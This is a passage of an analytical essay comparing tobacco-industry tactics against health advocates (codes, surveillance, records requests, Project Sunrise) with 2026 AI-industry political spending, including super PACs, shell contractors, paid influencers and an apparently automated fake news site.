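Jean Boddewyn, an advocate of self-regulation whom the tobacco industry paid as a consultant, argued that codes can be stricter than the law, that companies know their own business better than officials do, and that they are more willing to obey standards they have accepted. He had a point about strictness, since no American law in 1964 required models to look 25 or kept athletes out of cigarette advertisements. Courts might have struck down such a law, because the US Constitution gives commercial speech some protection.

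A code can also take effect sooner than a law. By the time the companies announced their code, they had already stopped advertising in college newspapers and handing out samples on campuses. In the worked example, a few years of modest benefits could outweigh a small chance of a better law much later.

A voluntary agreement sometimes achieves what the law would have required. In 1970 the FTC proposed requiring companies to disclose tar and nicotine levels in advertisements. The National Cancer Institute reports that the FTC suspended the proposal when five major manufacturers and three small ones agreed to disclose the levels voluntarily. They kept the agreement for decades. Compliance was easy to check because the numbers came from the FTC's test method and anyone could see whether an advertisement included them. But the numbers misled people. Machines measured them, while smokers took deeper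 puffs or covered the tiny air holes in the filter with their fingers, so they inhaled more tar than the advertisements indicated. A mandatory rule based on the same test would have had the same fault.

The terms of a voluntary code can also later become binding rules. In the 1990 version of the American code, the companies agreed to stop paying for their brands to appear in films. Researchers found that the companies were still pursuing such placements at least three years later. The 1998 settlement with the states then banned paid placements, and the states could enforce the ban in court. The voluntary promise had failed to restrain the companies, but it had made the practice awkward for them to defend.

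### Five tests for a code

The tobacco codes suggest five questions about any voluntary code: does it set specific duties, do outsiders monitor it, do violations bring penalties, does it cover every firm, and do companies cite it to argue against legislation?

A specific duty needs an agreed way to measure compliance. During the 1990s Philip Morris judged whether *Rolling Stone* was a young people's magazine by looking at who subscribed, and it advertised Marlboro there. In 2000, under the same rule, it began using figures on how many teenagers read the magazine, and stopped advertising there.

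Monitoring and penalties are of little use without each other. After the 1998 settlement, companies increased their spending in magazines with many young readers on advertisements for the brands most popular with teenagers, from $58.5 million in 1998 to $67.4 million in 1999. Spending fell back in 2000. In 2002 a California judge ordered RJ Reynolds to pay $20 million for exposing young people to its magazine advertising, and found that the company had made "absolutely no changes" to its campaigns after signing. The penalty was 200 times the maximum under the 1964 code, and the state's attorney general, unlike Meyner, did not work for the companies.

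How many companies a marketing code covers matters because a company that expects its rivals to keep advertising has a reason to stay out, or to agree only to rules that cost it little. Restaurant owners feared going smoke-free alone for the same reason.

| Test | US code of 1964 | British agreements | 2001 standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific duties | Some, but key terms were vague | Yes on warnings, less so on imagery | Some, such as the share of adult readers |
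| Outside monitoring | An administrator hired by the companies, until 1970 | A joint committee with the industry, from 1986 | None |
| Penalties | Up to $100,000 on paper | None, apart from the threat of a law | None |
| Coverage | Nine companies, of which two had left by 1967 | The main manufacturers | Three multinationals at the start |
| Cited against legislation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company may cite even a good code to oppose a law, so failing the last test does not prove that a code is a sham. If nobody is proposing a law, any restraint from a code is a gain. But once companies use the code to argue against a particular bill, the code has to do more good than the bill would be expected to do, given its chance of passing.

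## What did the companies do to the advocates themselves?

The companies tried to win over legislators and voters with codes, youth programs and allies. From the mid-1980s they also watched the people campaigning for tobacco-control laws, took up their time, attacked their motives and funding, and looked for ways to set them against one another.

Some of this was ordinary politics. A company may criticize its opponents, ask to see public records, complain when it thinks officials have broken the law, and negotiate with whoever seems most willing to compromise. It becomes deception when people hide who they work for to get something others would otherwise refuse them, or hint at wrongdoing they know they can't prove.

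### Spying on STAT and INFACT

Stop Teenage Addiction to Tobacco (STAT), which began in 1985, and INFACT, originally the Infant Formula Action Coalition, drew press attention to cigarette makers' conduct. *Tobacco industry surveillance of public health groups* (Malone, 2002) found that RJ Reynolds and Philip Morris used public relations firms and consultants to monitor the two groups until the mid-1990s.

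Some of the monitoring was unremarkable, such as the regular reports that the public relations firm Fleishman-Hillard sent RJ Reynolds, with copies of STAT's newsletter. But Burson-Marsteller assured Philip Morris that it could research INFACT "without any mention" of the company by having third parties ask for material. In 1992, a Fleishman-Hillard representative secretly taped sessions of a STAT meeting and later reported how hard it had been to keep the recorder hidden. According to UCSF's *Internal documents reveal tobacco industry surveillance of public health groups* (2002), the taping broke the meeting's rules, Massachusetts law and the code of ethics for business intelligence professionals.

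A 2024 review, *Intimidation against advocates and researchers in the tobacco, alcohol and ultra-processed food spaces*, describes a searchable database of people and organizations the industry considered anti-smoking. It also describes third parties who went through such organizations' bins in Asia and Australia. Mongoven, Biscoe and Duchin, the firm that ran Get Government Off Our Back, also gathered intelligence for cigarette makers. Carter writes in *Mongoven, Biscoe & Duchin* that the firm helped them damage tobacco control, including the World Health Organization's treaty.

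The companies wanted advance warning and material to use against the advocates. In a 1988 plan, the Tobacco Institute aimed to learn of anti-smoking announcements "before the fact". In 1989, INFOTAB, the industry's international intelligence body, advised executives to "discredit" activists, "ideally through third parties". Malone concludes only that surveillance "may obstruct public health initiatives".

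### A program with public files

In October 1991 the US government announced the American Stop Smoking Intervention Study, or ASSIST. The National Cancer Institute would give 17 states $135 million over seven years, and the American Cancer Society would help run the program. State health departments passed much of the money to local groups, which could press town councils for smoke-free laws and limits on cigarette advertising. Susan Stuntz of the Tobacco Institute told the industry's executives that ASSIST would hit them "in our most vulnerable areas".

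In *Tobacco Industry Challenge to ASSIST*, White, Bero and colleagues reviewed about 1,350 industry documents that mentioned ASSIST, 166 of which dealt with how to counter it. The Tobacco Institute and RJ Reynolds drew up lists of countermeasures within three days of the program's announcement. In July 1992, Philip Morris planners proposed an investigation "to discredit NCI, HHS and opponents", meaning the National Cancer Institute, its parent department and the health groups. The planners chose this aim when the program had done little that anyone could investigate, because the states were not due to begin carrying out their plans until that fall.

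White and colleagues found only one clear case of infiltration. In 1992 someone apparently working for a Denver public relations firm attended an ASSIST meeting in Fort Collins, Colorado, posing as a student, with "baggy clothes and backpack". The infiltrator reported that one of the advocates had suggested sending a spy to a local smokers' rights group.

### Requests for records

Freedom of information laws entitled the industry to most of the program's files, so it rarely needed spies. *Freedom of Information Requests*, a Tobacco Tactics page, quotes the Tobacco Institute calling requests to the states its "most useful means of gathering information about our opposition".

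In 1996 Thomas Briant, a Minneapolis lawyer who worked for the institute, said the files obtained through the requests in Minnesota were "like a road map" because they showed where and when advocates would seek ordinances and what restrictions they would propose. Briant's side then telephoned the towns to follow developments. The calls suggested that advocates were contacting fewer towns than their grants required. Briant thought the "chilling effect" of the requests and the health department's greater caution about lobbying might explain this.

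Answering the requests took a lot of work. The Los Angeles Times' *Legal Weapon*, a 1996 investigation, reported these estimates from state officials:

- Washington State's staff spent about 360 hours finding and copying more than 5,000 pages. That is nine weeks' work for one person.
- Minnesota's staff spent more than 300 hours.
- Colorado's costs came to $50,000 to $60,000 in staff time, or about a twentieth of what an average ASSIST state received in a year.

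Massachusetts hired a half-time lawyer to handle the requests. California was not in ASSIST but funded its own anti-smoking program with tobacco taxes. Stella Aguinaga and Stanton Glantz counted 59 requests to the state's tobacco-control office from 1991 to 1993, and at least 49 were linked to the industry or smokers' rights groups.

Journalists and campaigners also make public records requests like these, and a program that spends public money has to accept them. But the industry often concealed its role. In 1995 a consulting firm hired by Philip Morris asked all 17 states for lists of the groups they funded, without naming its client. The firm had no legal duty to name Philip Morris, and the states would have had to release public records anyway, but the concealment made it harder for them to see that the requests were part of one campaign. The requests are hardest to defend in Colorado,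 where industry lawyers asked for thousands of pages and never collected them.

### Complaints about lobbying

The industry searched the files mainly for evidence of illegal lobbying. The rules were confusing. Lobbying meant supporting or opposing a particular bill, so health departments could always use federal money to argue for a policy in general. Using the money to lobby Congress had always been banned, a ban on using it to lobby state legislatures took effect in October 1996, and a ban covering town councils began to apply to ASSIST in October 1998.

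The Tobacco Institute helped tighten these rules. It reported in December 1994 that "we were able to attach an amendment" to a law on federal contracts, forbidding contractors to use federal money to lobby even local councils. This is the campaign's clearest change to the law, though the evidence for the institute's role is its own claim. The amendment did not cover existing contracts, so it did not apply to ASSIST until the states' contracts came up for extension in 1998. The industry and its allies still cited it in complaints about ASSIST.

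In Minnesota, Briant supplied a grocers' association with material for a complaint against 16 anti-smoking groups in late 1995. In November 1995 he told the cigarette companies that the state had put the whole project on "indefinite hold". Jeanne Weigum, whose group was later cleared, said that "we did almost nothing in the way of tobacco control for about three months". Their accounts agree, though both had reason to exaggerate the effect. A few months after the complaint, the state ethics board cleared 14 of the groups (White and colleagues count 15) and cited the other two for not reporting $15 worth of staff time and a $40 expense.

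The complaint in Washington State was more deceptive. Stuart Cloud, a Seattle-area tobacconist, filed it in 1995, and the Tobacco Institute paid the legal fees. Before the press conference, the public relations consultant Bob Kahn told the institute he meant "to suggest abuse without actually claiming it". In December 1999, after ASSIST had ended, the health department paid a $2,500 penalty for failing to report the funding of four programs. The records requests had made advocates more careful even before the complaint became public. According to an October 1995 Tobacco Institute memo, the requests had worried advocates, who now said they would not contact legislators directly while the legislature was in session.

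The industry's allies in Congress also asked for a federal audit. In 1997 the health department's inspector general reported on eight suspicious activities. Six were legal and one was still under review. The eighth was a $1,470 advertisement about smoking in New Jersey casinos, which auditors at the National Cancer Institute later found to be a proper expense.

### The Colorado tax vote

In Colorado the complaints became part of an election campaign. Health groups backed a November 1994 ballot measure to raise the cigarette tax from 20 to 70 cents a pack. Walter Young, who directed the state's ASSIST project, had helped plan the measure before it officially went to the voters, when state law still allowed him to.

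The industry's side brought five legal actions. One was a lawsuit for the files that a private anti-smoking coalition kept in the health department's offices. The coalition had removed the files the day after the industry asked for them, but a court ordered their release. Another action accused Young and the department of breaking campaign law. It ended with a finding of three minor violations, including a mention of the tax in a newsletter and a presentation that nobody gave. The American Constitutional Law Foundation brought that complaint and two of the other actions, and the Tobacco Institute paid it $60,000 the following year.

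For a time the state attorney general's office would not represent Young, and he wondered whether he would have to mortgage his house to pay a lawyer. The local press called his conduct improper, drawing on excerpts that industry lawyers had supplied from the department's files.

In spring 1993, 72% of Colorado voters supported the tax increase, but 60% later voted against it. Young later wrote that the health groups' campaign was short of money and tied up in the legal challenges, and that the industry overwhelmed it by spending more than $5 million. Support for new taxes also often falls once opponents start advertising. The accusations may have contributed to the defeat, but nobody can separate their effect from the advertising's.

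### "Tax-funded politics"

In their standard messages, industry strategists called ASSIST a waste of taxpayers' money and a conspiracy of the left, and called its supporters greedy health professionals. Briant claimed that a Minnesota health official had privately called some of the groups "anti-smoking zealot groups". Smokers' rights groups repeated many of the same charges.

Although "zealot" was an insult, "taxpayer-funded" was an accurate description. By 1996 the movement supported thousands of people, and the National Cancer Institute was paying Glantz $600,000 over three years to study tobacco money in politics. Brennan Dawson of the Tobacco Institute said the program had "taxpayer money, and there are rules". In 1992 three US senators wrote that once the federal government paid for one side of a debate, there would be no debate. Several sentences of the letter closely matched an RJ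 Reynolds paper written months earlier, but the argument does not depend on who drafted it. Someone who wanted less smoking could still object to the government paying people to campaign for new laws.

Marc Manley of the National Cancer Institute replied that the institute's job was to reduce cancer and that tobacco was the leading cause of cancer. If smoke-free laws prevent more cancer than lectures do, funding only lectures would be odd. The companies had a commercial reason to prefer lectures. One of their consultants recommended putting all of ASSIST's money into schools and none into the community work, which he considered "the most objectionable" part of the program.

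The industry hid its help for some of the critics. *CancerScam*, a 1998 book by James Bennett and Thomas DiLorenzo, attacked ASSIST as "blatantly illegal tax-funded politics". In 1993, a Philip Morris manager, Josh Slavitt, arranged to send Bennett information on anti-smoking groups in Colorado. Slavitt told a colleague to remove every sign of the company from the package and, "if there is a cover note, shred it". A proposed company budget for 1994 included $50,000 to publicize the book. White and colleagues found no document showing that the company had recruited Bennett or DiLorenzo, who were already critics of health charities.

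### How the advocates responded

At first each state dealt with the requests alone, and some staff members became so afraid of lobbying illegally that they stopped doing things the law allowed. Later the states compared notes and saw that the requests were nearly identical. When Maine received one in November 1996, officials invited television crews to film the staff searching through boxes. A local editorial said the industry had bungled its use of the law. When a lawyer accused the Maine program of illegal lobbying, the attorney general's office found no evidence that the program had broken state law.

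Advocates also used the industry's methods against it. In New York they complained that the Tobacco Institute had failed to report its spending on a preemption campaign, and the institute admitted spending $443,072. After a second investigation, Philip Morris paid a $75,000 fine for unreported spending on entertainment and gifts, and the state banned its lobbyist for three years.

In Minnesota, Weigum's organization found an envelope under its office door in February 1996, two days before a vote on a bill to preempt local tobacco laws. It contained what appeared to be one of Briant's reports to the cigarette companies. A retailers' coalition had been claiming in the House to have no connection with the industry, and a legislator read the report aloud there. The House removed preemption from the bill, and the sponsors withdrew the bill.

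White and Bero (2004), in *Public Health under Attack*, conclude that the industry had a "chilling effect" on ASSIST, although tobacco executives were sometimes frustrated. There is better evidence that the industry delayed the advocates than that it defeated them. By the end of 1995, 1,006 communities had adopted local tobacco measures, and in 1996 only two of the 19 states that considered new preemption bills passed one. Suing a town directly could be more effective. RJ Reynolds helped pay for a shopkeeper's case against Preston, Minnesota, a town of 1,500 people that had restricted cigarette advertising in shops. The court struck down the ordinance, and the city of Stillwater dropped a similar plan.

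Even delaying the ordinances may have led people to smoke more. *Changes in smoking prevalence among U.S. adults by state and region* cites an evaluation of ASSIST in which cigarette consumption fell more in states with stronger policies and programs. Those states may have differed in other ways, so the policies may not have caused the difference.

### Project Sunrise

In 1995 Philip Morris began planning a different approach, called Project Sunrise. Staff imagined increasingly grim futures for the company and considered how to avoid them. In a 1996 document, quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *Project Sunrise*, the company attributed the advocates' strength to their funding, credibility and unity. It planned to reduce the first two, "drive a wedge between various anti groups" and "position antis as extremists".

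*Philip Morris's Project Sunrise* (McDaniel, Smith and Malone, 2006) describes the company's plan to divide the tobacco-control movement. Philip Morris would form relationships with people and organizations it considered moderate, isolate the rest, and present itself as a responsible business. It planned "carefully orchestrated efforts" to exploit existing disagreements. Preferring to negotiate with moderates is ordinary politics, but the company meant these relationships to weaken the movement its partners belonged to, and moderates who knew that might have stayed away.

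The plan was to run until 2006, and McDaniel and her colleagues present evidence that the company carried it out. Philip Morris approached health organizations about less harmful products and supported regulation by the FDA, which the industry had fought in the 1990s. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing* argues that the proposed rules gave the company most of what it wanted, and links the company's support for them to its aim of dividing the health groups. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009. A health group that worked for the law could therefore help Philip Morris while getting something the group had wanted for years.

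It is harder to say how much division the company caused. Advocates had quarreled over preemption in California's smoke-free law before Sunrise began. McDaniel and her colleagues wanted the movement to understand its disagreements better instead of trying to eliminate them. In Minnesota in 1997, one member of the health coalition wanted to compromise with retailers over a bill on sales to minors, but the others refused. Someone overheard a tobacco lobbyist say that when such coalitions start to lose, "they eat their own". The advocates adopted "Don't eat our own" as a slogan, stayed together and won one of the country's strongest laws of its kind, without preemption.

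## Do the AI industry's political groups work like tobacco's front groups?

AI developers, investors and executives gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 US midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Critics often call these groups fronts, a term that in its narrow sense requires a hidden sponsor. Most of the AI money doesn't fit that definition, because election filings name the main donors. But some of the groups have affiliates and contractors that are harder to trace, and a few of their campaigns look much more like the tobacco companies' work.

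### Two networks

The largest group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC that started in August 2025. A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), the group's stated mission is to fight policies that would hold back innovation, help China take the lead in AI or slow the spread of AI's benefits, and to fight anyone who supports those policies. It wants one national set of rules for AI in place of state laws.

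*Complaint* (2026), which the watchdog Campaign Legal Center filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in May, lists the donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, gave another $50 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. The AI company Perplexity gave $100,000. The total is about three times what the National Smokers Alliance took in from 1993 to 1996, before adjusting for inflation.

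Leading the Future passes much of its money to two other super PACs. It has given $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

The rival network, Public First, wants stricter regulation. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, launched it a few months later. Its central organization is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has given the nonprofit $40 million, according to *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), a report for the investigative site Bellingcat. The nonprofit has given $24.3 million to three super PACs, most of it to one for Democrats and one for Republicans.

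*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis of election filings for The Intercept (Sledge, 2026), reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Such a condition has limited force because a group can use one donor's money for staff and rent, then spend more of another's on candidates. Outsiders cannot see who the other donors are.

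### The race against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of advanced AI. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress from New York City. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge counts slightly less, $21.3 million between the two networks, which was 42% of their spending on primaries nationwide.

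Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. This is poor evidence that Leading the Future can defeat any candidate it chooses, since Bores's side had almost twice as much AI money, and Lasher also campaigned on AI safety.

The spending may have mattered more as a warning to others. Sledge traces the method to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish candidates who favored regulation and reward those who didn't. Leading the Future accepted the final RAISE Act, which the governor had insisted on weakening, but still opposed Bores because he had wanted a tougher one. A state legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could have concluded that a tough one would draw similar opposition. Bores, however, told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of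 Sledge's analysis.

### Advertisements about something else

Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. In Utah, Think Big told voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. The super PACs that Public First Action funds did the same in Texas, where they praised a Republican to some voters and a Democrat to others.

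Tobacco companies also learned to campaign on subjects other than tobacco. They helped fight an Oregon cigarette and beer tax by talking about crime and schools, and their Consumer Tax Alliance ran advertisements about gasoline. Distrust of AI now crosses party lines, so AI donors have a similar reason to campaign on subjects other than AI.

But the two industries hid their involvement from different people. RJ Reynolds used Get Government Off Our Back to hide its role from legislators. Leading the Future needs legislators to know who is behind it, because politicians can't fear its money, or feel grateful for it, without knowing where it came from. Voters, however, may not realize that a message about Donald Trump comes from AI investors, and they could find out only by looking up the super PAC's filings.

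Super PACs also make allies less necessary. Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, wealthy people and corporations have been able to fund unlimited independent election advertising through super PACs. An AI investor who wants a candidate to lose can pay for advertisements instead of persuading a taxpayers' association or a restaurant owner to complain.

### The Delaware companies

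The filings are less informative about where the money goes. By the end of April 2026, Think Big had reported paying 96.8% of its spending, about $6.5 million, to a firm called Lantern Production Consultants. American Mission had paid about 94% of its spending, $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both firms were registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025. Both gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses, and neither had a website. They supposedly sold services ranging from television advertising to text messages.

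The Campaign Legal Center argues that the two firms are shells through which the super PACs pay the people who do the work. If so, the law requires the super PACs to name those people. Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the center, suggested that the real contractors might not want to be publicly known. By late October, payments had grown to $21.3 million for Lantern and $17.4 million for Summit Ridge, according to Bot Mutiny. Leading the Future has told Wired that its tactics are legal. The FEC could not rule on the complaint in October because it had too few commissioners, so the allegation remains unresolved.

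Cigarette makers usually hid where the money came from, whereas the two super PACs are accused of hiding which contractors they paid. Even if voters care more about donors, contractors matter because they did some of the tobacco companies' most deceptive work, which researchers could later trace through invoices. If a super PAC's contractor set up a fake news site, no one could tell from a payment to Lantern.

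### What the money bought in November

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Sledge found a few days before the vote that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives results for the competitive races, including some in which the groups had spent their money in the primary:

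| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's super PACs, $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, about $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd House district | Public First, $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
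| North Carolina, 1st House district | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, which wants stricter rules, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th House district | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The Democrat who beat Graham had called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters went against AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. But most of the losers in the table were Republicans in a bad year for Republicans, and Democrats also won Senate races in Texas and Kansas that night. The losses are therefore weak evidence that AI money drove voters away, as tobacco money did in California once voters learned who was behind Proposition 188. A poll of more than 3,000 likely voters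 in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio gives the idea some support, though Guardrails Alliance paid for it. About three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate they knew an AI super PAC had supported.

The networks can still claim a good record by counting the safe seats. White says crypto groups give small sums to near-certain winners, which earns some goodwill and raises the groups' success rate. The Tobacco Institute's boast about the smoking bills it had defeated had the same weakness. In October, before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

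### Build American AI and the influencers

Leading the Future has an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which tries to shape opinion and does not disclose its donors. The people who run the two groups know each other well. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reports that Josh Vlasto, who is also a spokesman for Fairshake, and Zac Moffatt, a co-founder of the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, run Leading the Future. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, used to be a vice president at Targeted Victory.

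In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired that marketing agencies were offering influencers, including her, deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. A staff member at SM4, the agency running the campaign for Build American AI, said the campaign aimed to shift public debate subtly by presenting China's progress as a danger to Americans, according to a summary of Lorenz's findings in Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI companies. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group that opposes Leading the Future, says the campaign also sought "left-of-center" influencers with audiences of women interested in lifestyle and family, and that the resulting advertisements did not disclose who had paid for them.

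Influencers may well believe what they say about China, just as many of the restaurant owners the Tobacco Institute recruited believed what they said. But a viewer who hears a lifestyle influencer worry about Chinese AI will probably assume the idea is the influencer's own, and would judge it differently after learning about the $5,000. This part of the campaign fits the definition of astroturf because an interested party was paying for concern that was supposed to look spontaneous.

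Build American AI also claims nearly a million "grassroots" supporters. *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (Johnston, 2026) says the group built this list through extensive paid advertising. Tyler Johnston runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that investigates AI companies. The National Smokers Alliance recruited its millions in a similar way, and dues records later suggested that few cared enough to pay. Nobody has published comparable figures for Build American AI. Signing an online form shows some agreement, but takes even less effort than filling in a card in a bar.

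Build American AI does not hide its connection to Leading the Future, so it is doubtful that it counts as a front group, even though its donors are secret. Its contractors' work, however, did involve concealment.

### Acutus

Nathan Calvin is the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. In April 2026 he received an interview request from a Michael Chen, who said he was a reporter for *The Wire by Acutus*, a news site that had opened in December. Johnston could find no sign that Chen existed.

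Johnston ran the site's 94 articles through an AI detector, which classified 69% as entirely AI-generated and another 28% as partly AI-generated. The site's code was better evidence, since detectors make mistakes. It included a button labeled "Generate Story Draft" and referred to an "AI interviewer". For half of the articles, the final review took 44 seconds or less from the first correction to the last. The site published 42 articles that its software had marked as needing revision. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard professor, said he had been pleased to share his thoughts with what he took to be a group of independent journalists.

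One article attacked John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had said on a podcast that people would burn down data centers if they understood the risks. Acutus named the clients of Sherman's unrelated video business and asked them whether they would continue to work with him. Criticizing Sherman's remark was fair, but contacting his clients put pressure on his income. The clients could not have known that the "reporter" was probably software.

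Johnston's evidence that the AI lobby was behind the site was less direct. Only four posts on X had linked to Acutus, and the president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm, had written or shared two of them. Novus listed Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory had ties to Leading the Future. Each of these connections could have been ordinary business, and Johnston wrote only that the super PAC "appears" to have used the site. Futurism's *Pressing Matter* called the evidence striking but "not a smoking gun".

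"We were not aware of this platform until we saw the article," Leading the Future said in a reply that Obsolete reproduces. It said a contractor had apparently used Acutus without its knowledge, and that it had ended the contractor's engagement. Nobody has produced a document that contradicts this denial. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) accepts that the super PAC might be telling the truth, but points out that separate layers of consultants and agencies make such denials easy.

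Only about 15% of the articles concerned AI. Others favored drug makers, cryptocurrency companies, real estate groups and Republican Senate candidates, so Acutus was probably a service for several clients rather than Leading the Future's own front group. It was also cheap. RJ Reynolds needed members of its coalition to sign the opinion pieces it had written, and any of them could have refused. An automated site doesn't need anyone to sign its articles, but it also lacks the credibility that the members' reputations provided. With only four links on X, Acutus is unlikely to have changed many minds.

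### The "Jonathan Doomer" account

The most serious allegation concerns two anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked people who fear AI. The other, "John Doomer" (@JonathanDoomer), seemed to belong to one of those people. Two weeks before an attack on Altman's home, it posted a picture of an assault rifle with the phrase "we don't call 911". Critics say the account's operators posed as AI safety advocates to make real ones look violent.

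The posts are not in dispute, but who wrote them, and on whose orders, is much less certain. Lorenz and Johnston connected both accounts to Build American AI, according to Obsolete. The text of the Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* describes the accounts as "tied to people connected to" Leading the Future, which is a weaker claim than the one in its headline. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future*, a campaign page asking politicians to refuse the super PAC's money, lists "running" the account among the things investigators have "allegedly" caught the super PAC doing. The accounts' connection to people in the network is much better supported than the idea that the super PAC ordered the posts.

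The Tech Oversight Project also says Vlasto and an OpenAI executive, Jason Kwon, were among the few people who shared the network's content. Sharing it would not prove that they paid for it. OpenAI has responded to reports about Leading the Future's affiliates in general terms, saying the affiliates are separate from the company.

If the allegation is true, the account went further than most tactics tobacco companies used against their critics. In Project Sunrise, Philip Morris planned to make real advocates look extreme, not to invent violent ones. A payment record or a message approving the posts would settle whether the allegation is true, but nobody has an archive of the AI lobby's papers like the one tobacco researchers use.

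### How close is OpenAI?

Critics often call Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC", but OpenAI denies that it is. In June 2026, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that the Brockmans supported the group in a personal capacity, that the company did not direct it or see into its operations, and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". A spokesman had told Wired that the company had not funded or otherwise supported either Leading the Future or Build American AI.

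OpenAI seems to have been less distant from the group when it began. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, took part in the early conversations and, according to Wired, helped set it up. He says he has no part in its daily decisions and has given it no feedback since it started. Leamer called OpenAI a funder of Build American AI in a text message to a Transformer reporter, but OpenAI denied funding it. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, said he understood that Lehane could shut Leading the Future down if he wanted to, and offered to apologize if that was wrong. Obsolete notes that nobody corrected him, but the lack of a correction on social media doesn't prove he was right.

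OpenAI's leaders helped create Leading the Future and one of them is a main donor, but there is no public evidence that the company pays for the group or controls it. The difference may not matter much to congressional offices. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, said congressional staff routinely say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the arrangement benefits the company because politicians treat the group's money as OpenAI's, while employees who dislike the group's tactics can believe it has nothing to do with them. Some employees were not reassured and questioned Lehane about the group at a meeting in May.

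### The subpoenas

OpenAI has pressured some advocates under its own name. In 2025, while Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticized it, including Encode and the Midas Project. A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony, and either side in an American lawsuit can send one to people or groups outside the case.

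A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Calvin at home. It asked about Encode's funding and any connection with Musk, and for communications about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics.

Kwon, then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, and that the company had reason to ask who was behind the group. This is a fair explanation for the questions about money, since a group that enters a lawsuit can expect the other side to ask whether an opponent is funding it. It explains the interest in SB 53 much less well, unless OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding the campaign for the bill, and the company offered no public evidence that he was. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote at the time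 that "this doesn't seem great".

OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits resemble the tobacco industry's requests for the ASSIST program's files. Both were legal and took staff away from other work, though state health departments could bear this better than a nonprofit with a few employees. But unlike Philip Morris's consultants, OpenAI did not hide who was asking, and the nonprofits could ask a judge to narrow the demands.

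### Is the other side astroturf?

Supporters of lighter regulation make the same accusation against AI safety groups. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that it was frightening people into accepting rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Others point out that a few rich people have paid for much of the movement. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, has been among the largest donors. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, another group that OpenAI subpoenaed.

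The charge deserves the same test as the one against the industry's groups. Wealthy donors do not make an organization a front any more than Philip Morris's gifts made the ACLU one. The same questions about creation, control, money and belief apply to both sides:

| Organization | Who created and runs it | Known money | Is the sponsor hidden? | View held without the money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
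| Leading the Future | AI investors and executives; political consultants run it | $125 million, almost all from the Brockmans, Andreessen, Horowitz and their firm | No | Yes, by the donors |
| Build American AI | Leading the Future's circle | Undisclosed | Its donors are, but not its affiliation | Unclear for paid influencers |
| Acutus | Unknown, possibly Novus | Unknown | Yes | It had almost no human writers |
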